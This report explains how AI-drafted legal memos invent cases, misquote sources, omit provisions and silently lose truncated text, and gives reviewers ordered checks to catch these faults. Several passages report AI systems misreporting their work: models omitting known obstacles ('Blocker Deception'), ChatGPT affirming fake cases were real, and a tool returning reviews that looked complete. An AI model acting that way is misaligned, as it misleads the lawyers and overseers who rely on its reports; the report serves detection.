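# Invented, misread and missing content in AI-generated legal analysis, and how to detect it

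## What an AI legal analysis is and how it can fail its sources

An AI legal analysis is a research memo, contract review or case summary drafted by a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of writing to continue whatever text it receives. Lawyers now give these programs work that used to go to a junior colleague. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a set of test tasks modelled on that work. Each task gives the model a partner's instruction of about fifty words and the files of a client matter, and asks for a document that a partner could review. One task concerns a sale that involves a change of control, meaning a change in who owns or directs a company. Such a change often gives the company's trading partners a right to end or renegotiate their contracts. The model must search the seller's files, which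 include eight material contracts, find the provisions that the sale would trigger, and write a memo for the deal team and the board.

From here on, this report uses a smaller, invented matter of the same kind as its example. A buyer wants to acquire a manufacturer, which is the customer under a 300-page supply agreement. The last 30 pages contain two amendments. The buyer's lawyer uploads the agreement to an AI system and asks whether it restricts a change of control. The resulting memo contains 40 checkable claims and cites 12 authorities (cases and statutes). It concludes that the supplier may terminate after the sale but that nobody needs the supplier's consent beforehand. This conclusion is wrong, and the memo covers only three of the five provisions that bear on the question.

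| Provision (invented) | Page | Effect | Reached the model? | In the memo? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 1.1 | 6 | Defines control as more than half of the voting shares | Yes | Yes |
| Clause 22.4 | 118 | Supplier may terminate on 90 days' notice if one of its competitors gains control of the customer | Yes | Yes, without the words about competitors |
| Clause 22.5 | 119 | Customer must notify the supplier within ten days of a change of control | Yes | Yes |
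| Schedule 6, paragraph 9 | 214 | Volume discount ends "upon any such event" | Yes | No |
| Second amendment, paragraph 3 | 288 | Any change of control needs the supplier's prior written consent | No | No |

In this report, a claim is the smallest statement in an analysis that someone can check on its own. For example, "the supplier may terminate on 90 days' notice" contains two claims, that the supplier may terminate and that the notice period is 90 days. The source record is all the documents and law that the analysis should be based on. Here that means the full 300 pages, including amendments, and the law that governs them, whether or not the model received them.

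### From the question to the memo

Models process text in tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average at about three-quarters of an English word. The supply agreement is about 180,000 tokens long, or some 135,000 words. The model also writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it.

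The context window is the most tokens a model can take into account at once. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's Claude documentation, compares it to working memory and gives its size as one million tokens for the newer models and 200,000 for the others. The documents share this space with the system's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, the model's own reasoning and the answer itself. In a 200,000-token window, the supply agreement leaves 20,000 tokens for everything else. The software around the model determines what happens when the material does not fit. Anthropic's programming interface rejects an over-long input and returns an error, whereas a chat application may drop the oldest material as new material arrives.

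A database of case law or a big company's archive is far too large to fit in any model's context window. The usual solution is retrieval, in which software searches the collection for passages that seem to match the question and gives only those to the model. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) compares this to an open-book examination, since the model can draw on the text in front of it and need not rely on what it learned in training. The search may match keywords or compare embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. Both methods select passages that resemble the question, but those passages may not be legally relevant. A passage with the right words may come from the wrong jurisdiction, or from a rule that applies only under special conditions.

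Relevant provisions can also be hard to find in contracts. *AgentTune* (2026), a paper on training AI search tools, treats contract review as a search problem because a reviewer may have to connect a definition in one section to an obligation elsewhere that refers to it only as "such rate" or "the foregoing". Paragraph 9 of Schedule 6 is one such provision. It doesn't contain the words "change of control", so a search for them could easily miss it, and the model would then write its answer without it.

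Many newer systems work in steps. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model issues a command, such as a search or a request to open a file, the software runs it and adds the result to the context, and the model then chooses its next command. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions of US law. These agents could search the web, look up court opinions by keyword or citation, and fetch the full text. They stored what they fetched under labels they chose and could then query the stored documents, which let them use an opinion too long for the context window.

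An agent sees more of a large file collection than a single search would show it, but only in pieces. The software may limit how much text each command returns, as it does in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a version of the Harvey test. When the context window fills, the software may replace earlier material with a summary, which is called compaction. Anthropic's engineers warn that aggressive compaction can discard details whose importance becomes clear only later. The agent may therefore draft its conclusion without access to a clause it read earlier.

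The system in the invented example is simpler. It passes the uploaded file to the model, with no search and no connection to a case-law database. The model generates the memo's 12 authorities from its training.

### Faithfulness and legal correctness

Here, faithfulness means that an analysis agrees with its source record, both in what it says and in what it leaves out. The term does not usually cover omissions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the traditional meaning as the extent to which the input supports the output. (The survey is mostly about a different sense of the word, whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.) Under the traditional meaning, a summary that covers half the record accurately can be faithful. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reproduces the instructions of an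 automated "faithfulness" checker in actual use on AI-written clinical notes, which state that information missing from the note is not an error and must not be flagged. This narrow meaning is not enough for legal work, because a checker with those instructions would not flag a change-of-control memo that left out the consent requirement.

An analysis can represent its sources accurately but get the law wrong, or the reverse. Magesh and colleagues describe an answer from Lexis+ AI, a commercial research tool, about the constitutional standard for abortion restrictions. The answer linked to a real decision that no court had overturned, but it relied on that decision's description of an earlier case, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022, so the law it gave was out of date. Similarly, a memo could reproduce clause 22.4 word for word and then apply a rule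 of interpretation that the courts have abandoned.

The opposite case came before the High Court in London in 2025, in *R (Ayinde) v London Borough of Haringey*. The judge found one of the claimant's submissions "wholly logical, reasonable and fair in law", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Judge blasts claimant lawyers for “appalling professional behaviour” in JR proceedings*, but the case cited in support of it did not exist. New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025) reports that he could not make a finding that AI was to blame, so the judgment is an example of the pattern but not evidence of its cause.

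Magesh and colleagues grade each answer twice, once for correctness and once for what they call groundedness. Take the true statement that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. It is correct and grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right. If it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which concerns police questioning, it is still correct but misgrounded. If it has no citation, it is ungrounded, which they count as incomplete rather than as a hallucination because it makes no false claim about a source. An agent can also reach a correct final answer through a legal or procedural error, which *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents answering questions of Chinese law, labels "Right-Answer-Wrong-Reason".

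The questions are worth keeping apart because faithfulness to a contract is by far the easier of the two to settle. *Caveat Lector* (2024) points out that where a question calls for interpretation, there may be no single undisputed "legal ground truth" against which to judge an answer. Two competent lawyers might well disagree about whether buying the manufacturer's parent company would count as a change of control, but they should agree on whether page 288 contains a consent requirement. An analysis that is unfaithful to the contract has usually lost its value before anyone reaches the legal argument.

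### Where the failures arise

Hallucination is content that is invented, or that its source contradicts or does not support. A true statement can therefore be a hallucination. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) distinguishes content that contradicts the source from content that adds to it, and notes that the additions can be accurate facts from elsewhere. For example, if a memo attributes a correct delivery date to the supply agreement, but the date does not appear in the agreement, it is still a hallucination.

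The best-known form is fabricated authority, meaning a case, statute or quotation that does not exist. Citations follow a regular pattern of party names, court, year and volume number, and a model can reproduce that pattern without referring to a real decision. The seventh authority in the invented memo, *Marlow Castings v. Denholm Supply*, is cited for the proposition that courts read change-of-control clauses narrowly, but no court decided such a case. The proposition may still be sound, as in *Ayinde*.

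Misgrounding means citing a real source for a claim it does not support. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, constructed examples by altering accurate one-line descriptions of New York appeal decisions. They reversed the outcome, credited the majority with the dissent's view, or changed "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of". They also added plausible details, such as a filing date, that were not in the opinion. The invented memo similarly drops a condition when it gives the supplier a right to terminate on any change of control, because clause 22.4 limits that right to takeovers by a competitor. Its ninth authority is a real decision about the assignment of a lease, but the memo cites it for a point about share sales that the court never considered.

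Poor retrieval can produce misgrounding too. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real opinion by a different judge, probably because the search had matched the name "Luther" and the word "judge". Citations like this one look correct until someone checks the claim against the source. Magesh and colleagues therefore consider such errors potentially more dangerous than outright invention. A single legal brief can contain both kinds of error. Charlotin's database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case in which lawyers relied on ChatGPT.

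Some failures happen before the model starts. Silent truncation is the loss of part of the input or output without notice to the user. In the example, the software that reads uploaded files stopped at page 270, so the model received about 162,000 tokens, which included neither amendment. The memo still opens with the words "Based on a review of the full agreement", and later states that no provision requires the supplier's consent. That statement is true of the first 270 pages but false of the full source record, and it is the most expensive error in the memo. Nothing in the text shows that pages are missing. At most there is a sweeping negative such as "no provision", which reads the same whether the model had the whole document or nine-tenths of it.

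A missed provision is a relevant clause or rule in the source record that the analysis fails to report. Truncation explains why the consent requirement is missing, but not why the discount in Schedule 6 is, because page 214 did reach the model. Zhou and colleagues include omitted exceptions and dropped facts among the errors they look for in legal agents, alongside invented statutes and cases. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of models on Korean judicial work, includes a case summary that correctly reports that a mortgage contract was void because a party lacked decision-making capacity, but omits the Supreme Court's rebuttal of the lower court's reasoning. Every sentence in a summary like that can be true. Unlike invented content, an omission leaves the reader no words to check, and nobody could tell from the memo alone that the discount and the consent requirement went missing for different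 reasons.

Precision and recall separate what an analysis gets wrong from what it leaves out. Precision is the share of reported items that are relevant or correct, and recall is the share of relevant items that were found. The invented memo lists four provisions as bearing on a change of control. Three of them do, but the fourth, clause 17, is a "change control" procedure for altering product specifications and has nothing to do with ownership. Precision is therefore three out of four, or 75%. The agreement contains five relevant provisions, so recall is three out of five, or 60%. The memo lists all four items used to calculate precision, but a reader who has only the memo cannot calculate recall without knowing how many relevant provisions the agreement contains.

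Recall also weights every provision equally, although a consent requirement can delay a closing and a lost discount usually cannot. Grupen and colleagues refuse partial credit for a similar reason. In their view, a report that finds eight of ten risks is materially incomplete because either of the missing two might change the economics of the deal.

The last kind of failure is expressing doubt in the wrong place or not at all. The invented memo warns that the meaning of "control" may be open to argument, though clause 1.1 defines it in a single line, and it states without qualification that no consent is needed. A missing warning is harder to spot than a misplaced one because it is an omission. Overconfidence and sycophancy (yielding to the user's view without good reason) can both cause it. Tests of legal AI have mostly graded the answer, not whether it expresses doubt where it should. Drozdov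 and colleagues say future work should measure when an agent properly signals uncertainty, asks for clarification or defers to a human reviewer.

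## Checking that the system received every document

The most expensive error in the invented memo comes from 30 pages that never reached the model. A reviewer who checks every citation and quotation in the memo will not find it, because those checks cover only what the memo contains. It makes sense to establish first what text the model received.

### Where text drops out on the way to the model

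Several programs process a file between the upload and the model, and any of them can shorten it. One extracts the text. Some PDF pages contain text that software can copy, but others contain only an image, which a character-recognition program has to convert to text. If that program fails or never runs, the page comes out garbled or blank while the rest of the file goes through. Amendments are especially at risk because parties often sign them on paper and scan them, whereas the main agreement may come straight from a word processor.

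A tool may also reject a file without notifying the user. In *Silent Truncation*, a blog post about using AI models to review technical documents, Bryan (2026) reports that several models ignored files with certain extensions and gave no error message. One key file was accepted only after it was renamed to end in ".txt". Bryan's main complaint is that Mistral's Vibe platform took in only about 45,000 of one document's 243,000 characters (19%), yet returned a fluent review that seemed to cover the whole document. The text was cut when the file was uploaded or linked, but not when the text was pasted into the chat. This is one user's anecdote about one product, so it shows that such a cut can happen but not how often it does.

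Some makers publish a limit on upload size. In April 2024, LexisNexis (2024) announced that Lexis+ AI would accept up to 400,000 characters per document for questions and summaries, which it estimated at roughly 100 to 150 pages. The supply agreement has about 800,000 characters, at six per word including the space, so it would have been twice the limit. The 2024 figure may well be out of date. Because limits change often and a tool can apply different ones to summaries and searches, a reviewer should look up the current limit for the product and the task.

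A file under the upload limit may still be too big for the context window. The newest general models can easily fit a single contract. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which OpenAI released in November 2026, have a window of 1.05 million tokens, according to 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), a Chinese news report. They accept at most 922,000 tokens of input, because the output can take up the other 128,000. An application built on a model can set much lower limits than the model's own. The 45,000 characters in Bryan's account are perhaps 11,000 tokens.

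Smaller windows remain in use, particularly where an institution runs its own service. The University of Virginia's *Current Limitations*, a page for users of the university's AI service, gives a window of 65,536 tokens. At 600 tokens a page, that would hold about 109 pages of the supply agreement and miss clause 22.4 on page 118. The page warns of errors when a request exceeds the window, and advises users to monitor prompts and responses "to avoid silent truncation". Accumulated chat history and files can also fill the window, so a document that fits in a new conversation may not fit in a long one.

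Retrieval leaves out most of a collection by design. In *SCOUT*, a paper on reading very long texts, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that giving a model separate passages can break the connections between distant parts of a document. They also argue that any index or summary that software builds before the user asks a question can leave out details that no later step can recover. Their system searches and reads the raw text, keeping notes that each point back to a place in the document.

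The paper justifies this design by assuming that a given question needs only a small part of the text. That seems right for a question such as how much notice the supplier must give. The memo's statement that no provision requires consent is harder to support, because a consent requirement on a single unread page would make it false. A system can support such a statement only by covering the whole agreement, even if few of its pages turn out to be relevant.

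Agents can also lose text through capped command results and compaction. An agent that sees only the first part of a 300-page file has to issue more commands to read the rest, and it may not do so. For a lawyer, the danger of compaction is that it replaces the exact words of a clause with a paraphrase. "Any change of control needs the supplier's prior written consent" could become "amendments update pricing and consents". To limit the losses from compaction, OpenAI gave Codex, its coding agent, a way to keep notes from one context window to the next when it runs on GPT-6 Astra.

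### What each cutting rule puts at risk

When text does not fit, the software needs a rule for what to drop. Suppose a different tool from the one that stopped at page 270 can take only 120,000 tokens of the supply agreement. That limit is realistic. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 39 models for German public administration, set aside 8,192 tokens for the output of models that reason at length before answering. This leaves about 120,000 tokens of a 128,000-token window for everything else. The software used in *MÖVE* keeps the instructions whole and cuts the document from the end.

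Under that rule, the tool keeps pages 1 to 200 of the supply agreement and drops the last 100 pages, including both amendments. Other rules would also drop 60,000 tokens, but from other places.

| Rule | Pages lost (invented example) | Relevant provisions lost | Contract parts most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the end | 201–300 | Schedule 6 discount, consent requirement | Schedules, annexes, amendments |
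| Drop the middle | 101–200 | Termination right, duty to notify | Termination, assignment and liability clauses |
| Drop the start | 1–100 | Definition of control | Parties, definitions, term of the contract |
| Drop the passages ranked least relevant | Scattered | Probably the Schedule 6 discount | Cross-references, exceptions, definitions in unexpected wording |

Dropping the end is the most dangerous of these for an amended contract, because the remaining text reads as a complete contract but is out of date. The memo could quote every clause accurately even if none of those clauses is still in force. Dropping the middle would leave the consent requirement in place but remove the supplier's right to terminate, so the memo would cover only the first obstacle. Chat applications that discard their oldest material may drop the start of a contract, including the definitions that almost every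 later clause depends on.

Ranking by relevance is the only rule that takes the question into account. Cohere, a company that supplies language models to businesses, offers it as an automatic setting. According to Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?*, the software splits the documents into chunks, ranks the chunks by relevance and drops the lowest-ranked until the rest fit. It never drops the last few messages of the conversation, and it returns an error if those messages and a single document do not fit. For the buyer's question, the clauses that contain "change of control" should rank high. Paragraph 9 of Schedule 6 lacks those words, so it would probably be among the first dropped.

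In *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, Khan and T (2026) tested several ways to handle texts longer than a model's input limit. They used Laya, a small model that picks an answer to a multiple-choice question about a text. In its standard setting, Laya reads at most 512 tokens, including the question, and its software cuts off the end of longer texts. The test documents were 1,000 or 1,800 tokens long, with the decisive passage in one of seven positions. Keeping only the start gave the right answer 28% of the time, keeping only the end 32%, and keeping half from each end 34%. Choosing the sentences that shared the most significant words with the question and its answer options gave 32%. Reading the whole text in overlapping sections and taking the most confident answer did best, at 40%, but the model had to run six to eleven times.

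Those scores are low partly because Laya performs poorly when the input includes irrelevant text, even if nothing is missing, so the ranking may not hold for larger models. The effect of the decisive passage's position is more likely to hold. Each rule helped when the passage was in the part it kept, and only the overlapping sections worked about equally well wherever the passage was.

Another experiment by Khan and T resembles a contract with amendments, where the later text is supposed to prevail. They put two passages that pointed to different answers into one document, 900 tokens apart. On questions about whether a text was positive or negative, Laya's answer matched the earlier passage in 71% of pairs when both fit in the window, and in 84% when the window ended before the later one.

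### Why the answer gives no warning

In Khan and T's tests, Laya's confidence did not drop when the decisive passage lay entirely beyond its window, so it gave no useful warning that text was missing. The tests used 1,800-token documents and four window sizes. Without the passage, Laya was right 26.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. Its average stated probability for the chosen answer was 0.57 whether or not it could read the passage, and the probabilities distinguished the two kinds of request no better than chance.

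Further training on long documents made Laya much more accurate when it received the decisive passage, but no better at signalling that the passage was missing. The retrained version answered correctly 68% of the time when the passage was visible, with an average probability of 0.87, and 27% of the time when it was not, with an average probability of 0.82. Khan and T then considered a rule that accepts only answers with a probability of at least 0.9. It would have accepted answers to 59% of the requests whose decisive passage was missing, and 65% of those answers were wrong. Among accepted answers where the passage was visible, 18% were wrong. A firm that chose such a threshold by testing short documents would get false assurance about answers on long ones.

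The study covers one small model and artificial documents, and Laya chooses among fixed options, whereas a legal system writes prose. But the explanation does not depend on the model's size. A model computes its output from the tokens it receives, so it cannot use the missing ones. A larger model might detect a sentence that breaks off, or a contents page listing a schedule that never appears. There is no such clue when the file reader stops at page 270, where the original agreement ends.

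A model's claim that it read the whole document is worth almost nothing as evidence, because the model generates its reply from the same shortened text, which looks like a whole document. Asking can still be useful, since a "no" is worth acting on. In Bryan's account, the Mistral tool had produced several confident reviews before Bryan asked whether it had read an entire document. It replied that a limit had cut the file at about 46,666 characters, and that the same had happened to the earlier files.

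An agent may also have evidence of a gap but leave it out of its report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) describes two tests in which the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The accompanying safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), discusses this behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz's commentary on the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes the card's summary that both models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra.

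When an agent tries and fails to open a file, its own record includes the failed attempt, whereas silent truncation gives the model no sign that anything is missing. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce how often the agent leaves such failures out of its answer. A legal product that uses the same models might not include similar instructions, so a reviewer should look for failed steps in the log rather than rely on the memo to mention them.

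### When the answer itself is cut short

Length limits also apply to output. The University of Virginia warns that responses may stop mid-sentence when the token budget runs out. Readers can easily spot a broken sentence but may miss a cut between two items of a list. For example, a table of five provisions that ends after the third looks like a complete table of three.

A model's written reasoning can count toward the same output limit as its answer. Dalerci and colleagues reserve four times as much output space for reasoning models as for other models with large context windows. On a difficult question, the reasoning may leave too little room for the memo, which then omits the provisions that come last in the list.

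Programming interfaces usually return the reason the model stopped, such as a normal ending or the length limit, but a chat application may not show it. In that case, the lawyer can ask the model to state the number of provisions before listing them and to end with a fixed closing line. If the closing line is missing, the answer is incomplete. If the software assembled the memo from several responses, the closing line shows only that the final part reached its end, and an earlier part may still have been cut short. Comparing the stated count with the number of provisions listed gives some protection against that.

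### The checks, in order

The reviewer should first list the documents that ought to exist, using the deal's own index and references inside the agreement. The list should not come from the upload folder, because the folder doesn't show which files were never uploaded. The reviewer then records the number of pages and tokens in each document and compares them with what the system reports having processed. This comparison is enough to find the fault in the original example, where the agreement has 300 pages and the file reader processed 270.

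The figure of 180,000 tokens for the agreement is based on OpenAI's average. Khan and T found about 1.3 tokens per word in their material, which would give 175,500. The difference is equivalent to seven or eight pages, so a missing short amendment could go unnoticed. Khan and T recommend counting with the model's own tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and leaving a margin for the question and instructions. They also note that tables and text in other languages use up the available space faster. If the processed total equals a published limit or is a round number such as 120,000, the software probably stopped there.

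If the product lets users see the extracted text, the reviewer next searches it for the last sentence of every document and looks for pages with few or no characters, which usually means the software failed to read a scan. The reviewer also compares two or three scanned pages with the originals to see whether figures and defined terms came through correctly, because a missing "not" or a misread percentage can do as much harm as a missing page. This check only covers steps up to extraction. Even if the extracted text is perfect, its last third can still be cut off if the text exceeds the model's context window.

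Truncation flags and tool logs cover part of that later stage. Laya's software sets a flag whenever it drops any text, and in Khan and T's test it set the flag for every request that had lost its decisive passage. Two-thirds of the flagged requests still contained the passage in full, though that share reflects how Khan and T built the test. They advise responding to a flag by reading the text again with a larger window or a different cutting rule, rather than throwing the answer away. A flag also covers only text dropped at its own stage. If the file reader has already stopped at page 270, the next program receives a shorter file, fits all of it into the window and sets no flag.

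For an agent, the log should show which files it opened, which pages each command returned, which commands failed and when compaction occurred. The reviewer compares this with the list of documents and marks any page range the agent never opened. For a retrieval system, the equivalent record is the set of passages the search passed to the model for this question. If page 288 is not among them, the memo's finding of "no provision" has no basis, even though the amendment is in the index. Notes tied to places in the source, like those in the system by Zhang and colleagues, make this comparison much quicker.

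Many products show no log. The reviewer can then ask for a list of every heading with its page number and check it against the document itself. The agreement's contents page is a poor substitute because it predates the amendments, so a list that omits them would still match. The model can also copy the contents page, which arrives in the first few thousand tokens, and list Schedule 6 correctly without having received any of the schedule's text. A complete list is therefore only weak evidence that the text arrived, though a missing heading is worth investigating.

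Exact quotations are better evidence that the system received the whole document. The reviewer asks for specific sentences from the start, middle and end, and from every attachment, then compares each with the original. Standard clauses make poor tests because a model can produce a plausible governing-law clause without having seen the one in the document. A part number, a delivery address or an unusual price is much harder to guess.

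Questions spaced evenly through the agreement detect a single continuous gap more reliably than questions about random pages. If a third of the 300-page agreement is missing and the reviewer asks about five random pages, the chance that all five are present and the gap goes unnoticed is (2/3)⁵, or about 13%. If only the last 30 pages are missing, the chance is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. One question every 25 pages makes twelve for the whole agreement, and any gap of 25 pages or more will contain at least one of the pages asked about. A short amendment can still fall between two of those pages, so each attachment needs its own question.

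Bryan recommends a quicker version, which is to ask one question that can be answered only from the end of the document. That would have exposed the cut in the Mistral tool, which kept the beginning. It doesn't work if the software keeps both ends and drops the middle. If the tool in the example kept 60,000 tokens from each end, it could quote page 300 perfectly and still be missing pages 101 to 200, which contain the supplier's right to terminate and the customer's duty to notify.

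Even if the model quotes every requested page correctly, it may not have used those pages in its analysis. In a retrieval system or an agent, asking for a sentence from page 288 starts a new search, which may find a page that the model didn't receive while writing the memo. The quotation then shows only that the page is in the system. The test works best when run before drafting starts, in the same conversation, and again after any compaction. A wrong quotation doesn't prove that a page is missing, because a model can misquote or overlook text it did receive. The extracted text or the log will usually show whether it received the page.

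The remedy for missing text depends on why it is missing. A failed scan needs a new scan or a typed copy. If an agreement is too long, the lawyer can use a system with a larger context window or divide the agreement into parts and ask the same question about each. The parts should overlap by a page or two so that no clause is split between them. Each part should also include the definitions and the amendments, because clause 22.4 depends on the definitions in clause 1.1, and an amendment may have changed the wording on page 118. The reviewer then repeats the count and the quotation test on every part, and discards the first memo instead of adding to it, because the system reached its conclusions without the missing pages.

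## Checking that cited cases and quotations exist

The model generated the 12 authorities in the invented memo from its training, so even a complete upload does not help the reviewer check them. The reviewer has to look each one up elsewhere.

### How a model produces a citation to nothing

A lawyer would cite *Adcock-Ladd v. Secretary of the Treasury*, a real American decision, as 227 F.3d 343, 350 (6th Cir. 2000). The case is in volume 227 of the third series of the *Federal Reporter* (F.3d), a printed collection of appeal decisions. It starts on page 343, and the passage the lawyer relies on is on page 350. The brackets give the court, which is the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, and the year.

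A model chooses each token of a citation by how likely it is to follow the text so far. The citation of a famous decision appears many times in the training text, so the correct digits are by far the most likely. An obscure decision may appear once or never. Many volume and page numbers are then about equally likely, but the model still outputs one of them. Unless the software adds a search, nothing checks the citation against a list of real decisions.

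Invented quotations arise in the same way. Judges reuse many phrases, so a model can easily produce a sentence that a court might have written about sentencing or frivolous claims.

A legal database helps by putting real decisions into the model's context. When the context includes the text of an opinion with its citation at the top, the model will most likely copy that citation, so wholly invented cases should become rarer. But a search may find nothing useful, and the model may then rely on its training. Even with the right opinion in the context, the model still generates a quotation word by word and can paraphrase inside the quotation marks. The commercial research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested had access to legal databases, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives their hallucination rates as 17% to 33%. That range includes misgrounded answers as well as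 false ones.

### The court record from *Mata* to late 2026

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT to research a reply to the airline's motion to dismiss. They cited at least six decisions that do not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the claimant's lawyers at first stood by them. According to Charlotin's entry on the case, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated.

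One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. According to the judge's opinion, it replied that the cases were real and could be found in Westlaw, LexisNexis and the *Federal Reporter*. (Westlaw and LexisNexis are the two main commercial databases of US law.) ChatGPT had not searched either database. It generated this answer the same way it had generated the citations, so the answer was not evidence that the cases existed. A current system that can search may do a real lookup when asked this question, but the reviewer should rely on the answer only if the log shows both the search and the decision the system opened.

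Nearly three years later, lawyers were still filing briefs that cited many invented cases. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the Sixth Circuit sanctioned two lawyers over briefs with more than 24 fake citations, according to Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*. The briefs also attributed invented quotations to real cases. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) describes one, a sentence about frivolous claims that several briefs attributed to page 350 of *Adcock-Ladd*. The sentence is not in that decision, which concerns whether lawyers' fees should be based on rates in the claimant's home market or the defendant's.

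In *United States v. Farris*, decided by the Sixth Circuit in April 2026, every cited authority was real, but three quotations did not appear in the sources cited for them. A lawyer's office had uploaded court documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI product, to produce a first draft of an appeal brief. The file was still named "CoCounsel Skill Results" when it reached the court. Two of the quotations were attributed to earlier Sixth Circuit cases and one to the official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines. The judges searched for the same or similar wording elsewhere and found none, which made a mix-up between sources unlikely. The lawyer conceded that AI had produced all three. He had spent six hours working on the draft, but editing does not reveal an invented quotation if nobody opens the source.

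Government lawyers have made the same mistakes. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court found, as the claimant had complained, that a federal attorney's filing contained fabricated quotations and misstated what cases had decided. In India, the Madhya Pradesh High Court criticised a state government for citing a Supreme Court ruling that does not exist, according to Bar & Bench's *Madhya Pradesh High Court slams State for citing fictitious case law*.

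Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) covers an English judgment of 29 October 2026, *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*. A senior prosecutor's written record of her decision to continue a case against a child referred three times to *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529, which does not exist. She later said she had meant a 2009 House of Lords decision, *R v JTB*, but the child's lawyers objected that her legal propositions were not in that case either. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference to the outcome. Their judgment does not mention AI. The Guardian reported that the citation came from an AI summary in an internet search, and the prosecution service attributed the error to internet research. Lawyers can therefore pick up a fabricated case from an internet search, even if they don't use a chatbot.

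### Why the court cases give no error rate

Charlotin's database had 2,184 cases on 12 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 by 23 November. To qualify, a decision must discuss the use of AI more than in passing, and the court must have found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation is not normally enough, though Charlotin makes some exceptions at his discretion.

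Under these rules, the list includes only errors that somebody noticed, a court wrote about and Charlotin found. It can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings contain unnoticed errors or how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. A single entry can also cover ten fake citations, as the one for *Mata* does, so the total number of entries is not a count of fake citations.

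Rates for particular products are no easier to work out. Vaquill AI examined the 587 US entries that involve a lawyer and found a named tool in only 117. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT may lead only because more people use it.

The number of known cases varies by source. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library found 1,058 US cases in Charlotin's database, 889 decisions with a warning label on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw. The federal counts were fairly close, at about 720, 673 and 645, but Charlotin's state-court count of about 340 was more than twice Westlaw's 152. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) uses wider criteria that include suspected and disputed incidents. Lee warns that its figures do not establish how often different groups make such errors.

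Growth in the database is also hard to interpret. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) describes an "explosion" of incidents in 2025, with fabricated citations the most common type. Robert reports a decline since then, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. He may be right, but the latest figures are probably too low. The database grew by 150 cases between 12 October and 23 November, but only 117 cases belonged to the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must have come from earlier quarters. The totals for recent quarters will keep rising as more decisions are found.

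Hallucinated citations are easier to count in science than in law, because papers are public and researchers can check their references in bulk. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025 alone. A comparable audit of law would need a large sample of court filings, including those that no judge questioned.

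### What controlled tests have measured

Tests with a fixed set of questions make it possible to calculate an error rate. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), by Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, is the best-known early example. It asked models about randomly chosen real US federal cases, such as which court decided the case or who wrote the opinion, and compared the answers with official data. For harder questions, such as what the case held, it asked more than once and looked for contradictory answers. Law360 Canada's *Prevalence of AI hallucinations in the legal context* gives hallucination rates from 69% for ChatGPT 3.5 to 88% for Llama 2.

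Those figures are out of date because they come from 2022 and 2023 models that had no search tool. People also often mistakenly cite them as the share of AI citations that are fake. Most of the test's questions supplied a real case, so a wrong answer was usually a false statement about a decision that exists.

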